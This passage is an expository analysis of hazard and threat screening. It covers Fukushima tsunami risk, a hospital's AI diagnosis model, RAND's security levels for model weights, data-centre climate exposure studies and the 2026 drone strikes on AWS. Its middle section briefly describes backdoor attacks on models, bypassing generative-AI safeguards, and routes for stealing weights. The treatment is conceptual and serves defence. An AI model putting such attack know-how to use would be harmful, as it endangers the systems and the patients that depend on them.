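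TEPCO described its calculation as hypothetical for similar reasons. The civil engineering society's method for assessing tsunamis did not include any from the trench off Fukushima, and nobody had settled on a model of the wave's source. According to TEPCO's timeline, the company submitted an interim report for an earthquake safety review in March 2008 and left tsunamis to the final report. On 3 March 2011, it asked the education and science ministry to change a draft about the Jogan earthquake because it thought the draft gave the impression that such earthquakes had been frequent.

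Eight days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. According to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres above the local reference level and the water was 4 to 5 metres deep across most of the seaward side of the main building area. The cores of three reactors melted, and Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later concluded that the flooding had disabled an emergency power system at Unit 1.

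TEPCO had estimated that a tsunami would exceed the plant's design level about once in 10,000 years, and had concluded that the risk of core damage was not high. But to meet the main American threshold of one core damage event in a million years, the plant would have had to survive 99 out of 100 such tsunamis without core damage.

The half-event formula would have given a less reassuring figure. The four centuries of records contained no comparable earthquake, so the formula gives 0.5/400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year. In November 2011, the Headquarters published a revised evaluation that put the average interval between earthquakes of this type at about 600 years, or 1.7 × 10⁻³ a year. The close match is partly luck, but either figure would have been a good reason to keep the tsunami on the list. TEPCO couldn't have used the formula to decide how high to build a wall, because it gives the same frequency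 for every wave missing from the record.

Inquiries start from the warning that came true, and TEPCO's managers may have received other warnings that did not. Even so, their reasons for waiting all concerned uncertainty about the wave, and none was evidence that it would be small. According to the International House of Japan (2026), the American operators' institute INPO suggested in 2012 that a habit of challenging assumptions might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami and keep the cores cool.

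The American Nuclear Society questions why the plant's design did not use about 1,000 years of historical data. It adds that American plants must withstand the worst natural events known or estimated to have occurred in the last 10,000 years, so flooding there should not exceed the design by this much. This conclusion may be too confident, since written records in the United States cover only a few centuries and engineers have to estimate the rest. Lin warns that the "probable maximum" event in a plant's safety report may not be the maximum possible one.

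### Four rules for an undecided hazard

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a hazard matters, analysts need a default rule.

| Rule | Cost if the hazard is negligible | Cost if the hazard is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Retain it | Study time, and perhaps protection that nobody needed | Study time and the protection |
| Drop it | None | A loss with no preparation, and an estimate of risk that was too low |
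| Ask experts | Their fees and several weeks | The same, plus the loss if they all underestimate the hazard |
| Design for the loss, whatever its cause | A backup that costs money every year | The backup, plus any loss it fails to prevent |

Dropping the hazard takes the least work at the time of the decision. The rule is reasonable if the worst outcome is mild and the hospital could recover quickly, but the Japanese council applied a similar rule where the worst outcome was a disaster.

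In *expert elicitation*, analysts ask several experts for their estimates and reasons, and combine the answers using weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous tsunami comes 10⁻³ times a year if tsunami earthquakes can occur anywhere along the trench, and 10⁻⁵ times a year if they occur only in known places. If the experts give the first theory a weight of just 10%, the mean is:

0.1 × 10⁻³ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year

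The minority view accounts for more than 90% of the result, so a majority vote would have discarded the most important information. Japan's civil engineering society included both theories in its study of tsunami probabilities. However, elicitation can't give weight to an earthquake that none of the experts considers possible.

Designers can prepare for a loss, such as a power failure, without identifying the hazard that would cause it. TEPCO, for example, had assessed that Fukushima Daiichi could last eight hours without power. More portable generators on high ground would have helped whether the cause was a tsunami, a storm or something nobody had thought of. The backup has to survive whatever disables the main system, which is hard to guarantee when the hazard is unknown.

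The hospital can protect itself against late diagnoses by keeping enough radiologists to read urgent scans without the model. Wrong diagnoses are harder to guard against, because the staff must first notice that something is wrong. Suppose the hospital handles 200 scans a day and a second radiologist reads ten of them, chosen at random, without seeing the model's marks. If an unknown hazard makes the model wrong on one scan in 50, the second radiologist would find an error about every five days. The model would have marked about 20 scans wrongly by then, so the check limits the harm but doesn't prevent it.

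### How much work a doubtful hazard deserves

The most serious objection to retaining hazards by default is that the work has no natural end. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Special Committee on Safety Goals from 2001 to 2004, described this problem to the Investigation Committee. Critics had told him that plants should be ready for the worst possible case, and he answered that he could think of a worse case than any they proposed. Engineers can't keep finding and fixing scenarios forever, so they need a safety goal to determine where to stop. He thought one in a million a year was the limit of what human wisdom could achieve.

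For similar reasons, Fiely and colleagues object to studying very rare hazards in detail. Lin adds that designers can't assume hazards so extreme that nobody could afford to build the plant.

These are good arguments for a stopping rule, but they would not have justified ignoring the tsunami. Kondo said his committee never discussed tsunamis, and TEPCO's own figure for a wave above the design level was about 100 times his limit. Work on that hazard stopped long before reaching that limit.

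Keeping a hazard on the list also doesn't oblige anyone to study it forever or to build for its worst case. More study is worthwhile only while its results could change a decision. If the hospital would sign a contract with a second data centre whether a solar storm lasted a day or a month, it doesn't need to find out which is more likely. If a study would cost more than the protection, the hospital should probably buy the protection.

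The hospital would do best to retain most poorly characterised hazards, set a fixed budget for studying each one, and spend more on backups that work whatever the cause. When the budget runs out, the analysts can mark the hazard as undecided and record their pessimistic estimate and the date or discovery that would make them look again. The undecided category has to carry few automatic duties. The Japanese council's staff demanded strong evidence because listing an earthquake immediately created a legal duty to plan for it. A hospital that required a full study of every listed hazard would give its analysts the same reason to leave hazards off the list.

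## Deliberate threats

An attacker who learns that a hospital has stopped watching one route into its systems may start to use that route. Deliberate hazards differ in this way from all the others on the hospital's list, including the poorly characterised ones. Floods, for example, don't become more frequent because analysts have stopped studying them. Analysts therefore need other ways to list and screen deliberate hazards.

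### What a threat model contains

A *threat model* states which attackers, aims, means and routes a defence should cover. It does the job that a hazard list does for natural hazards. For one kind of attacker, the hospital's might read:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Correct marks on every scan, delivered in time |
| Attacker's aim | To extort money by stopping the readings |
| Access | Can send emails to staff but can't enter the building |
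| Knowledge | Knows which companies supply the hospital, but not how the model works |
| Resources | A small criminal group with a few weeks to spend |
| Routes covered | Stolen passwords, infected attachments and suppliers' remote connections |

If the attacker were a scanner technician instead, the access entry would change and the hospital's email filters would be useless. A claim that the system is "secure against hackers" specifies none of these details, so nobody could test it. Any attacker or route missing from the threat model is in effect screened out, even if the analysts never discussed it.

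### The NIST and MITRE lists

Analysts can take many of the entries from published lists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker can have three goals against a model that classifies or predicts, like the hospital's. An attack on availability keeps users from getting timely service, for example by overloading the model. An attack on integrity makes the model give the answer the attacker wants, such as "no bleed". An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which people bypass a model's safeguards.

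An attacker's capabilities can include control over the training data, the model, the input data or the source code, or merely the ability to send queries. These capabilities are useful for screening because each attack requires certain ones. In a *backdoor* attack, for example, the attacker trains the model to respond wrongly to a hidden pattern, and usually needs control of both the training data and the later inputs. A hospital that can show that outsiders can't alter its scans has an argument for screening out this attack, although an attacker who controls the source code might still be able to carry it out.

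The hospital can't rule out an attack just because the model's design is secret. Vassilev and colleagues describe *black-box* attacks, which need little or no knowledge of the system, as the most practical kind. *White-box* attacks assume full knowledge of the system and are mainly used to test defences against the worst case.

The NIST list omits failures that involve no attacker, and it leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity lists. It therefore excludes ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, so a hospital that relied on the NIST list alone would probably overlook its most likely attack. According to RAND (2024), the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and reportedly hit 40% of health care organisations.

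MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a list called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). RAND compares its role to that of ATT&CK, MITRE's list for computer systems in general. Both describe attackers' tactics (what they try to achieve at each step) and the techniques they use, which helps analysts follow an attack from start to finish and look for places to stop it. Neither the NIST list nor ATLAS determines which attacks a particular hospital should study, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends so much on how a system is used.

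### Screening by the attacker's capability

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* screens threats by how capable the attacker is. It concerns the theft of a frontier model's *weights*, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes for stealing a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribery, and scores how feasible each route is for five classes of attacker. It draws on interviews with 32 experts. A route that scores 1 out of 5 for a class is screened out for that class, so defences against it become necessary only at the first security level whose attackers score above 1. Eight routes are screened out for the three weakest classes but not for the two strongest.

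| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop | What a developer accepts by stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Theft by professionals, even with moderate effort |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts | Theft by employees and determined criminal groups |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Theft in a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency |
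| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions | Theft in one of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most of those top-priority operations | Theft in the remainder |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since offered a first set of requirements for developers to build towards, but that doesn't show that anyone meets them. A developer that stops at SL4 accepts that a leading state could probably steal the weights if it wanted them badly enough. The developer couldn't get them back, since the thief could copy them without limit. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

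A low feasibility score can mislead because it describes a single operation. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. RAND also warns that strong protection on one route doesn't make up for a gap in another. A heavily guarded data centre is little help if a researcher has a copy of the weights on a laptop. This still happens at some developers, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

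Scores can also go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. An attack route that only states could use in 2024 might be available to criminals a few years later.

The levels also cover only one asset. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* separately lists 44 routes for stealing the ideas behind a model, because someone can give away an idea in a brief conversation.

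### The levels in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published exclusions of this kind. Its original 2023 policy tied protection to the possible consequences by requiring stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed certain capability levels, such as the ability to help create dangerous weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. In the same month, Anthropic changed a footnote that had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. The new footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND's similarly named SL3 covers insiders, whom RAND's experts generally considered a significant source of risk.

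Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and one of the measures affected is a RAND security level. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that ASL-3 protections still apply to Anthropic's models, that security must now cover insider threats, and that the policy names SL4 in its advice to the industry. On these accounts, Anthropic recommends SL4, which is not a claim to have reached it.

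### When attackers change route

Unlike the nuclear criteria, which screen by frequency, RAND screens by capability. To see why frequency is a poor guide here, suppose criminals try to break into the hospital's systems ten times a year, nine times with stolen staff passwords (route A) and once through the scanner supplier's remote connection (route B). Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so the hospital should expect one break-in a year.

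Route B accounts for only 0.1 break-ins a year. The analysts drop it, and the hospital spends its whole budget on closing route A. They expect break-ins to fall by 90%. In fact:

break-ins a year = (attempts already using B + attempts that move from A to B) × chance of success through B

If all nine attempts move to route B, the hospital still has one break-in a year. If half of them move and the rest stop, it has 0.55 break-ins a year. If route B is also easier, with a 20% chance of success, and all nine move, break-ins double to two a year. Attackers had rarely used route B because they had not needed it.

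The records may also misrepresent which routes attackers use. RAND's experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. A count of known attacks therefore gives too much weight to clumsy ones.

Past frequencies still have some use in predicting untargeted attacks. Criminals who send the same infected email to a million addresses don't study the hospital's defences, so last month's attack rate is a fair guide to next month's.

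### Cox's critique

Many analysts of terrorism have used a formula that resembles the nuclear screening test:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here *threat* is the probability of an attack, *vulnerability* is the probability that the attack succeeds, and *consequence* is the resulting loss. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that risks calculated this way can't simply be added together, that the scores can't show how best to divide a budget, and that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a server room is unlocked on half of all days, and an intruder will make one attempt this year, which succeeds only if the door is unlocked. The average vulnerability is 0.5, but an intruder who checks the door and waits until it is unlocked is certain to succeed.

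An estimate of which attacks are likely can become wrong because the attacker knows it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked as most likely never happen.

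Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know other things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack:

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

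A defender who sees only the bottom row would protect against A. But B works better for both groups, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If better protection against A pushes everyone towards B, the success rate roughly doubles for each group. (The 91% comes from just 11 attempts, so a real attacker couldn't be sure of it either.)

Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have. Ezell also objected that simple examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. One counterexample can show that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does or whether another method does better in practice.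 A Combating Terrorism Center review of more than 60 works found that the field still defines terrorism risk by the formula's three terms: threat, vulnerability and consequence.

### Alternatives to estimating the attacker's probabilities

Analysts can leave estimating the likelihood of an attack until last. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) start with the features of the asset and list the plausible ways to attack it. They then assess the consequences of each attack, the asset's vulnerability to it, and finally its likelihood. An analyst who screens after assessing consequences or vulnerability can drop attacks that would do little damage or be too hard to carry out, without relying on what attackers have done so far.

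Cox prefers to model the attacker's choice. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker with the least damaging option. Brown and Cox give an example in which a successful attack on either of two targets would kill a million people. An attack on target A has a 30% chance of success and one on target B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. Their figures give these expected deaths:

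| Defence | Attacker goes for B | Attacker finds out whether B would work, and tries A if not | Attacker goes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 30,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 60,000 |

A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and protects B heavily, which is the best choice if the prediction is right. But if the attacker can do some research first, lightly protecting both targets saves more lives. It also has the best worst case, with 144,000 deaths compared with 300,000 or 612,000 for the alternatives. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging, together with systems that can keep working or recover quickly after an attack.

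To model an attacker's choice, analysts need to know the attacker's options and aims, which a hospital usually does not know well enough. It would be more practical for the hospital to screen threats by consequence and ease of attack, and then, before closing any route, to ask which route the attackers would try next.

### Which threats the hospital can drop

With wrong and late diagnoses as the loss of concern, the hospital's analysts might decide as follows:

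| Threat | Decision | Reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on the servers | Retain | Ordinary criminals can do it, and diagnoses would be late |
| Altered scans | Retain | An employee or intruder could cause a wrong diagnosis |
| Tampering with the model or its training data | Retain | The hospital can't inspect all the developer's suppliers |
| Theft of the model's weights | Drop | The hospital's own copy keeps working, and the thief can't use the stolen one to harm patients |
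| Finding out whose scans were in the training data | Drop here, but pass to the privacy team | It changes no diagnosis |
| A state operation aimed at this hospital | Drop | No state has a strong reason to single it out |

The assumption about stolen weights needs the most care. A thief who has the model can study it and work out which small changes to a scan would hide a bleed. The analysts can drop the theft from the analysis only if the defences against altered scans would work even against someone who knows the model completely. A digital signature, which the scanner adds to each file and the server checks, could provide that protection as long as nobody has tampered with the scanner.

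The last exclusion covers only operations aimed at the hospital. It doesn't cover malicious software that spreads to the hospital by chance, or an attack on the data centre aimed at another customer. After the 2026 strikes on data centres, such an attack could be physical. The analysts should reopen the exclusion if, for example, the hospital begins to treat senior politicians.

All three exclusions apply to this hospital's diagnoses. The model's developer has more to lose from a theft and would probably have to retain theft as a hazard.

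### What falls between safety and security teams

Safety teams usually start from a harm and ask how often it could happen, while security teams start from an asset and ask who could attack it. Khlaaf describes the two communities as working in silos. A hazard can go unaddressed when each team has a sound reason to drop it.

Suppose the hospital has two network links to the data centre, and each is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, and the safety team drops the double failure as too rare. The security team finds that an intruder with one administrator's password could switch off both links for days, but gives this attack a low priority because no patient data would leak. As a result, neither team has studied the attack, even though it would delay every marked scan.

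Security scores can hide similar problems. Khlaaf points out that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws, rates individual vulnerabilities and doesn't model threats to the design as a whole. A flaw that lets someone reorder the queue of scans might get a modest score even if it could leave a stroke patient at the back of the queue.

A security measure can also be a safety hazard. RAND's requirements for SL5 put security well ahead of availability, which makes sense for weights that a state wants to steal. If the hospital did the same and disconnected its servers at every sign of an intruder, false alarms would delay urgent scans. The safety team therefore needs to include the security team's emergency procedures in its hazard list.

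Khlaaf suggests treating threats as one type of hazard within a wider safety analysis, an approach known as *security-informed safety*. At the hospital, the security team could check whether somebody could deliberately cause each hazard that the safety team dropped for being rare. The safety team could check whether each threat that the security team dropped for exposing no data could make a diagnosis wrong or late. The hospital would have to restrict access to the results, because a list of dropped hazards and the assumptions behind them would be very useful to an attacker.

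## Screening the physical hazards to an AI data centre

A full screening considers every physical hazard to one site and gives a reason for each decision. For the hospital's data centre, the loss considered here is an outage that stops the marked scans for more than a day, because the hospital can cover a shorter gap by calling in extra radiologists. Suppose its managers will ignore any hazard that causes such an outage less than once in 1,000 years (0.001 times a year). This limit is invented, like the details of the site.

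### Twelve hazards at one site

The data centre stands near a river on a plain, 200 kilometres from the hospital. The grid fails there twice a year, and one failure in 20 lasts more than a day. A generator in the basement has fuel for three days.

| Hazard | Criterion | Decision | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | Frequency and consequence: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 a year, which is not below the limit | Retain | Any flood that enters the building also reaches the generator |
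| Extreme heat | Severity: the cooling is designed for 40°C and the local record is 39°C | Retain | A warming climate will probably break the record |
| Drought | Impact | Drop | The cooling water circulates in a closed loop and needs little topping up |
| Wildfire | Distance | Drop the flames, retain the smoke | There is no woodland within 10 kilometres, but smoke could travel further and clog the air filters |
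| High wind | Severity: the design covers the strongest wind expected on the plain | Drop | The cooling units on the roof are fixed as firmly as the roof itself |
| Earthquake | Frequency and consequence: 0.0002 × 1 = 0.0002 a year | Retain, although it is below the limit | A strong earthquake could also injure people in the city, who would need urgent scans |
| Lightning | Frequency and consequence: about 0.0003 a year | Drop | A new generator controller arrives within three weeks |
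| Solar storm | Frequency and consequence: just under 0.01 a year, from the earlier estimate | Retain | The outages in that estimate last more than a day |
| Grid failure | Frequency and consequence: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year | Retain | The generator fails in one long power cut out of 20 |
| Nearby industry | Distance | Drop | Somebody checks the planning notices for new depots and factories |
| Aircraft crash | Frequency: about 10⁻⁷ a year, even if every crash causes a long outage | Drop | No more than about 50,000 flights a year pass over |
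| Armed attack | No criterion settles it | Retain | Past records give no usable frequency, and another customer could attract an attacker |

The lightning figure uses the earlier estimate of 0.006 grid failures a year during the wait for a new generator controller. One in 20 of those failures lasts more than a day, which gives 0.0003 a year.

Three of the dropped hazards could still cut the power from far away. Wind and wildfire can bring down transmission lines, and drought can reduce the output of a hydroelectric dam. The analysts dropped them because they assumed that the grid's record of two failures a year already includes such events. A 20-year record probably includes many storms, but it may not include a severe drought. Several decisions depend on the grid figure, so the analysts should check it before any other.

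A second data centre would help with most of the retained hazards, but each hazard affects where it should be. It needs to be in a different river valley to avoid the flood and on a different grid to avoid a grid failure. A solar storm could still disrupt both grids at once, and an armed attack could reach any site within range of the same weapons.

### What the siting standards require

ISO/IEC 22237 is an international standard for data-centre buildings and equipment, based on the European standard EN 50600. According to *ISO/IEC 22237 Data Center Standard*, a guide from the German certification company TÜV NORD, operators must complete a business risk analysis before claiming compliance. They rate the probability of each event from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), and its impact from 1 (loss of non-critical services) to 4 (loss of critical service or loss of life).

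Operators use the results to choose an *availability class*, which determines how much spare equipment they need. A class 1 data centre has a single path for power and cooling, while a class 4 data centre has several and can tolerate a fault at any time except during maintenance. The analysis also determines how well the site must withstand external events such as floods, lightning, earthquakes and explosions. Some requirements apply only if the operator has identified the corresponding risk.

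ISO's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures* (2024), the part of the standard on buildings, covers the choice of location, an environmental risk analysis of the natural and human-made surroundings, and the supply of utilities. A separate specification covers earthquake analysis.

TÜV NORD objects that the standard names many risks without specifying which measures each one requires. Of two operators on the same floodplain, one could rate the probability of flooding as "very low" and the other as "medium", and they would then have different obligations. The company adds that certificates from different assessors are hard to compare. It sells assessments based on its own, more detailed criteria, so it has an interest in this criticism. The objection still seems fair, because a scale from "very low" to "high" leaves much more to the analyst's judgement than a threshold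 such as 10⁻⁶ a year.

TIA-942, an American standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association, also rates data centres at four levels. Under its original 2005 edition, a data centre at the highest level had to be at least 8 kilometres from an airport and 0.8 kilometres from major roads and from coastal or inland waterways. At the level below, the minimum distances were 1.6 kilometres for airports and 91 metres for roads and waterways. Later editions have replaced this one, so designers need to check the current figures.

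A fixed distance is easier to check than a risk rating because anyone with a map can do it, but it is a crude measure of many hazards. A data centre one kilometre from a river and one metre above it is more likely to flood than one on a hill 200 metres from the bank.

### Three studies of exposure

Several organisations have estimated how many data centres are in hazardous places. *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026), by the climate-risk analytics firm First Street, covers 97 markets that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield identified, including Northern Virginia and London. First Street reports that 54% of data-centre capacity is under "chronic" stress from heat or drought, and that 79% is exposed to the "acute" hazards of flood, wind or wildfire.

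A market counts as having chronic stress if it has at least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C) or droughts of at least 15 consecutive weeks. For acute hazards, the thresholds are flooding across more than 7.5% of the surrounding area or average maximum winds above 55 miles an hour. The report states no threshold for wildfire. (It also gives the world's data-centre capacity as about 114 megawatts. That figure must be in gigawatts, since a single campus planned in the United Arab Emirates is meant to have five.)

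*2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026), by the analytics firm XDI, assesses 2,595 planned buildings against 11 climate hazards. XDI classes a building as high-risk if the expected yearly cost of damage is at least 1% of the building's replacement cost, excluding the servers. It found 154 such buildings, or 6%, assuming weak construction. XDI had to assume a construction standard because developers have not published detailed specifications for most planned sites. It scores heat separately because heat usually interrupts a data centre's operation without damaging the building.

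Esparza, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk*, mapped 2,660 data centres in the United States. They took the risk of six natural hazards from an index by FEMA, the US emergency agency, and added records of power cuts from 2014 to 2022. They then used a statistical test to identify "hot-spots", which are high-risk census tracts whose neighbours are also high-risk. Of the data centres, 34% were in hot-spots for hurricanes, 30% for tornadoes and 29% for earthquakes, but only about 10% for wildfires or river floods.

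| | First Street | XDI | Esparza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the percentages count | Capacity worldwide | Planned buildings worldwide | Existing US data centres |
| Geographical unit | A city or regional market | A single building | A census tract, or a county for power cuts |
| Earthquakes included | No | No | Yes |
| Heat included | Yes | Separately | No |
| Test for high exposure | Fixed weather thresholds | Expected damage to the building | High risk compared with other tracts |

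### Why the studies disagree

Some of the largest differences between assessments come from which hazards they include. First Street ranks Johor in Malaysia as the riskiest of its 97 markets, while XDI classes none of the 18 buildings planned in Malaysia as high-risk. XDI leaves heat out of that classification, though it separately rates the risk of disruption from heat in Malaysia as high. First Street ranks the San Francisco Bay Area among its ten least exposed markets but doesn't consider earthquakes, so an investor who relied only on that ranking could overlook the risk from the San Andreas fault.

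Thresholds also matter, because a data centre can fail in weather that is ordinary elsewhere. London is First Street's second least exposed market, yet the same report describes how cooling systems at Google and Oracle data centres there failed in July 2022, when the temperature passed 40°C. London has far fewer than the 50 days a year above 32°C that First Street uses as its heat threshold, but the cooling failed because the heat exceeded what its designers had planned for. Under the severity criterion, analysts would compare the highest plausible temperature with the design limit rather than rely on a count of hot days.

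The choice of geographical unit can also change the result, even if the hazard stays the same. Suppose a market has ten data centres of equal size, two of which stand on a floodplain. If 8% of the market's area floods, it is above First Street's threshold and all ten count as exposed, but if 7% floods, none do. In a study of individual buildings, 20% would count as exposed in both cases.

This probably helps explain why First Street places 86% of capacity in the Americas in markets with high acute risk, while XDI classes only 4% of planned American buildings as high-risk. A market can have floods or strong winds without much expected damage to a particular building. The global figure of 79% also largely reflects the Americas, which must hold roughly four-fifths of the capacity for First Street's regional percentages to match its global totals.

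Some national rankings are fragile because they are based on few buildings. XDI ranks the Netherlands as the sixth riskiest country, although First Street has Amsterdam among its ten least exposed markets. XDI rates three of 12 Dutch buildings (25%) as high-risk, but none if it assumes the most resilient construction. In Vietnam, it rates two of three buildings as high-risk, and assuming better construction does not change that number.

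The results of Esparza and colleagues depend on FEMA's index, which estimates expected losses in each area, taking account of social vulnerability and the community's ability to recover. A tract full of expensive buildings can therefore have a higher score than an empty one with the same earthquake hazard, although a data centre would shake equally hard in either. The study's combined results for earthquakes and power cuts are also doubtful, because the counts in every category are identical to those for earthquakes alone. Either the power cuts made no difference or the table contains an error.

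The study's top recommendations for new data centres are Koochiching County in Minnesota and Schoolcraft and Houghton counties in Michigan. None had a data centre, and each had more than 500 power cuts in the nine years of records. They may still be good sites, but the score covers only hazards, outages, property values and social conditions, not whether a large data centre could get enough electricity there.

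XDI's work on indirect risk is more useful for a screening. For 138 real or planned sites in Europe, XDI modelled the time lost to direct damage, then added failures of power, roads, water and suppliers. Adding these failures made the loss ten times larger, which supports drawing the system's boundary around everything the service depends on. The absolute figure is less convincing. XDI reports an average loss approaching 2%, or about a week a year, while the industry's stricter reliability ratings allow 1.6 hours a year. If the 2% describes the end of the century, when XDI expects losses to have tripled, today's loss would still be more than two days a year.

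XDI and First Street both sell climate-risk analysis, so they benefit if investors worry about climate risk. First Street argues that investors underprice it. Insurers also have a stake. XDI cites a projection by the reinsurer Swiss Re that yearly premiums for data centres will rise from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion by 2030. But an insurer can lose customers if it exaggerates the danger, and has to pay the claims if it underestimates it. Operators and landlords benefit from low estimates, which make a building easier to finance and sell. A buyer can reduce the effect of these interests by asking what threshold is behind each rating and how the result would change if that threshold were slightly different.

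### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

None of these studies includes armed attack. Reactor risk assessments also leave out war, as the Nuclear Energy Agency remarked in its discussion of very rare events. That omission became hard to defend for data centres in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three *availability zones*, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers can run copies of a service in several zones so that it survives the loss of one. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the zones in a region are physically separate but lie within 100 kilometres of one another. Guards, fences and cameras protect the buildings from intruders, but AWS did not design these measures to stop missiles.

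The regional war began on 28 February. The next day, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department cut the power to both the building and its generators, according to AWS's first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Any serious fire could lead to the same loss of mains and backup power, so an analysis that relies on generators during a fire needs to account for what the firefighters will do.

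*Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), on the outage-tracking site Pingoru, preserves a copy of a fuller notice posted late on 2 March, Pacific time. Drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and another strike had landed close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Two of the three UAE zones were significantly impaired. The third was working normally, but some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two.

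The failures affected basic computing, file storage and database services, and the console customers use to manage their systems. They disrupted banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact centre. The effect on AI services is less clear. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

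Backup zones in the same region failed together. In the UAE, two zones were impaired within about two days. In Bahrain, the second zone failed in April, before AWS had restored the first, and the whole region went offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that caught fire. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had at first worked normally. AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026).

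A calculation with invented figures shows why analysts might not expect this. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance of losing at least two zones is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of losing at least two zones is about one in 3,400. If there is also a 1% chance of a war that disables two zones, the chance is more than 30 times higher. Adding a fourth zone nearby would do little to reduce it.

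Warning time differed between the two countries. In the UAE, the first strike came about a day after the war began, which left too little time for most customers to move. In Bahrain, AWS began advising customers to leave after the strike in March, and most had left by the time the region went offline in April. In *AWS Outage* (2026), the software company Red Hat told customers in the UAE region on 2 March to recover from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. This worked only for customers who already had a remote backup or could still copy their data.

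Analysts who use this incident to estimate how long outages last will need to check their source. Pingoru's record marks the incident as resolved on 21 April, after 49 days, but in September AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

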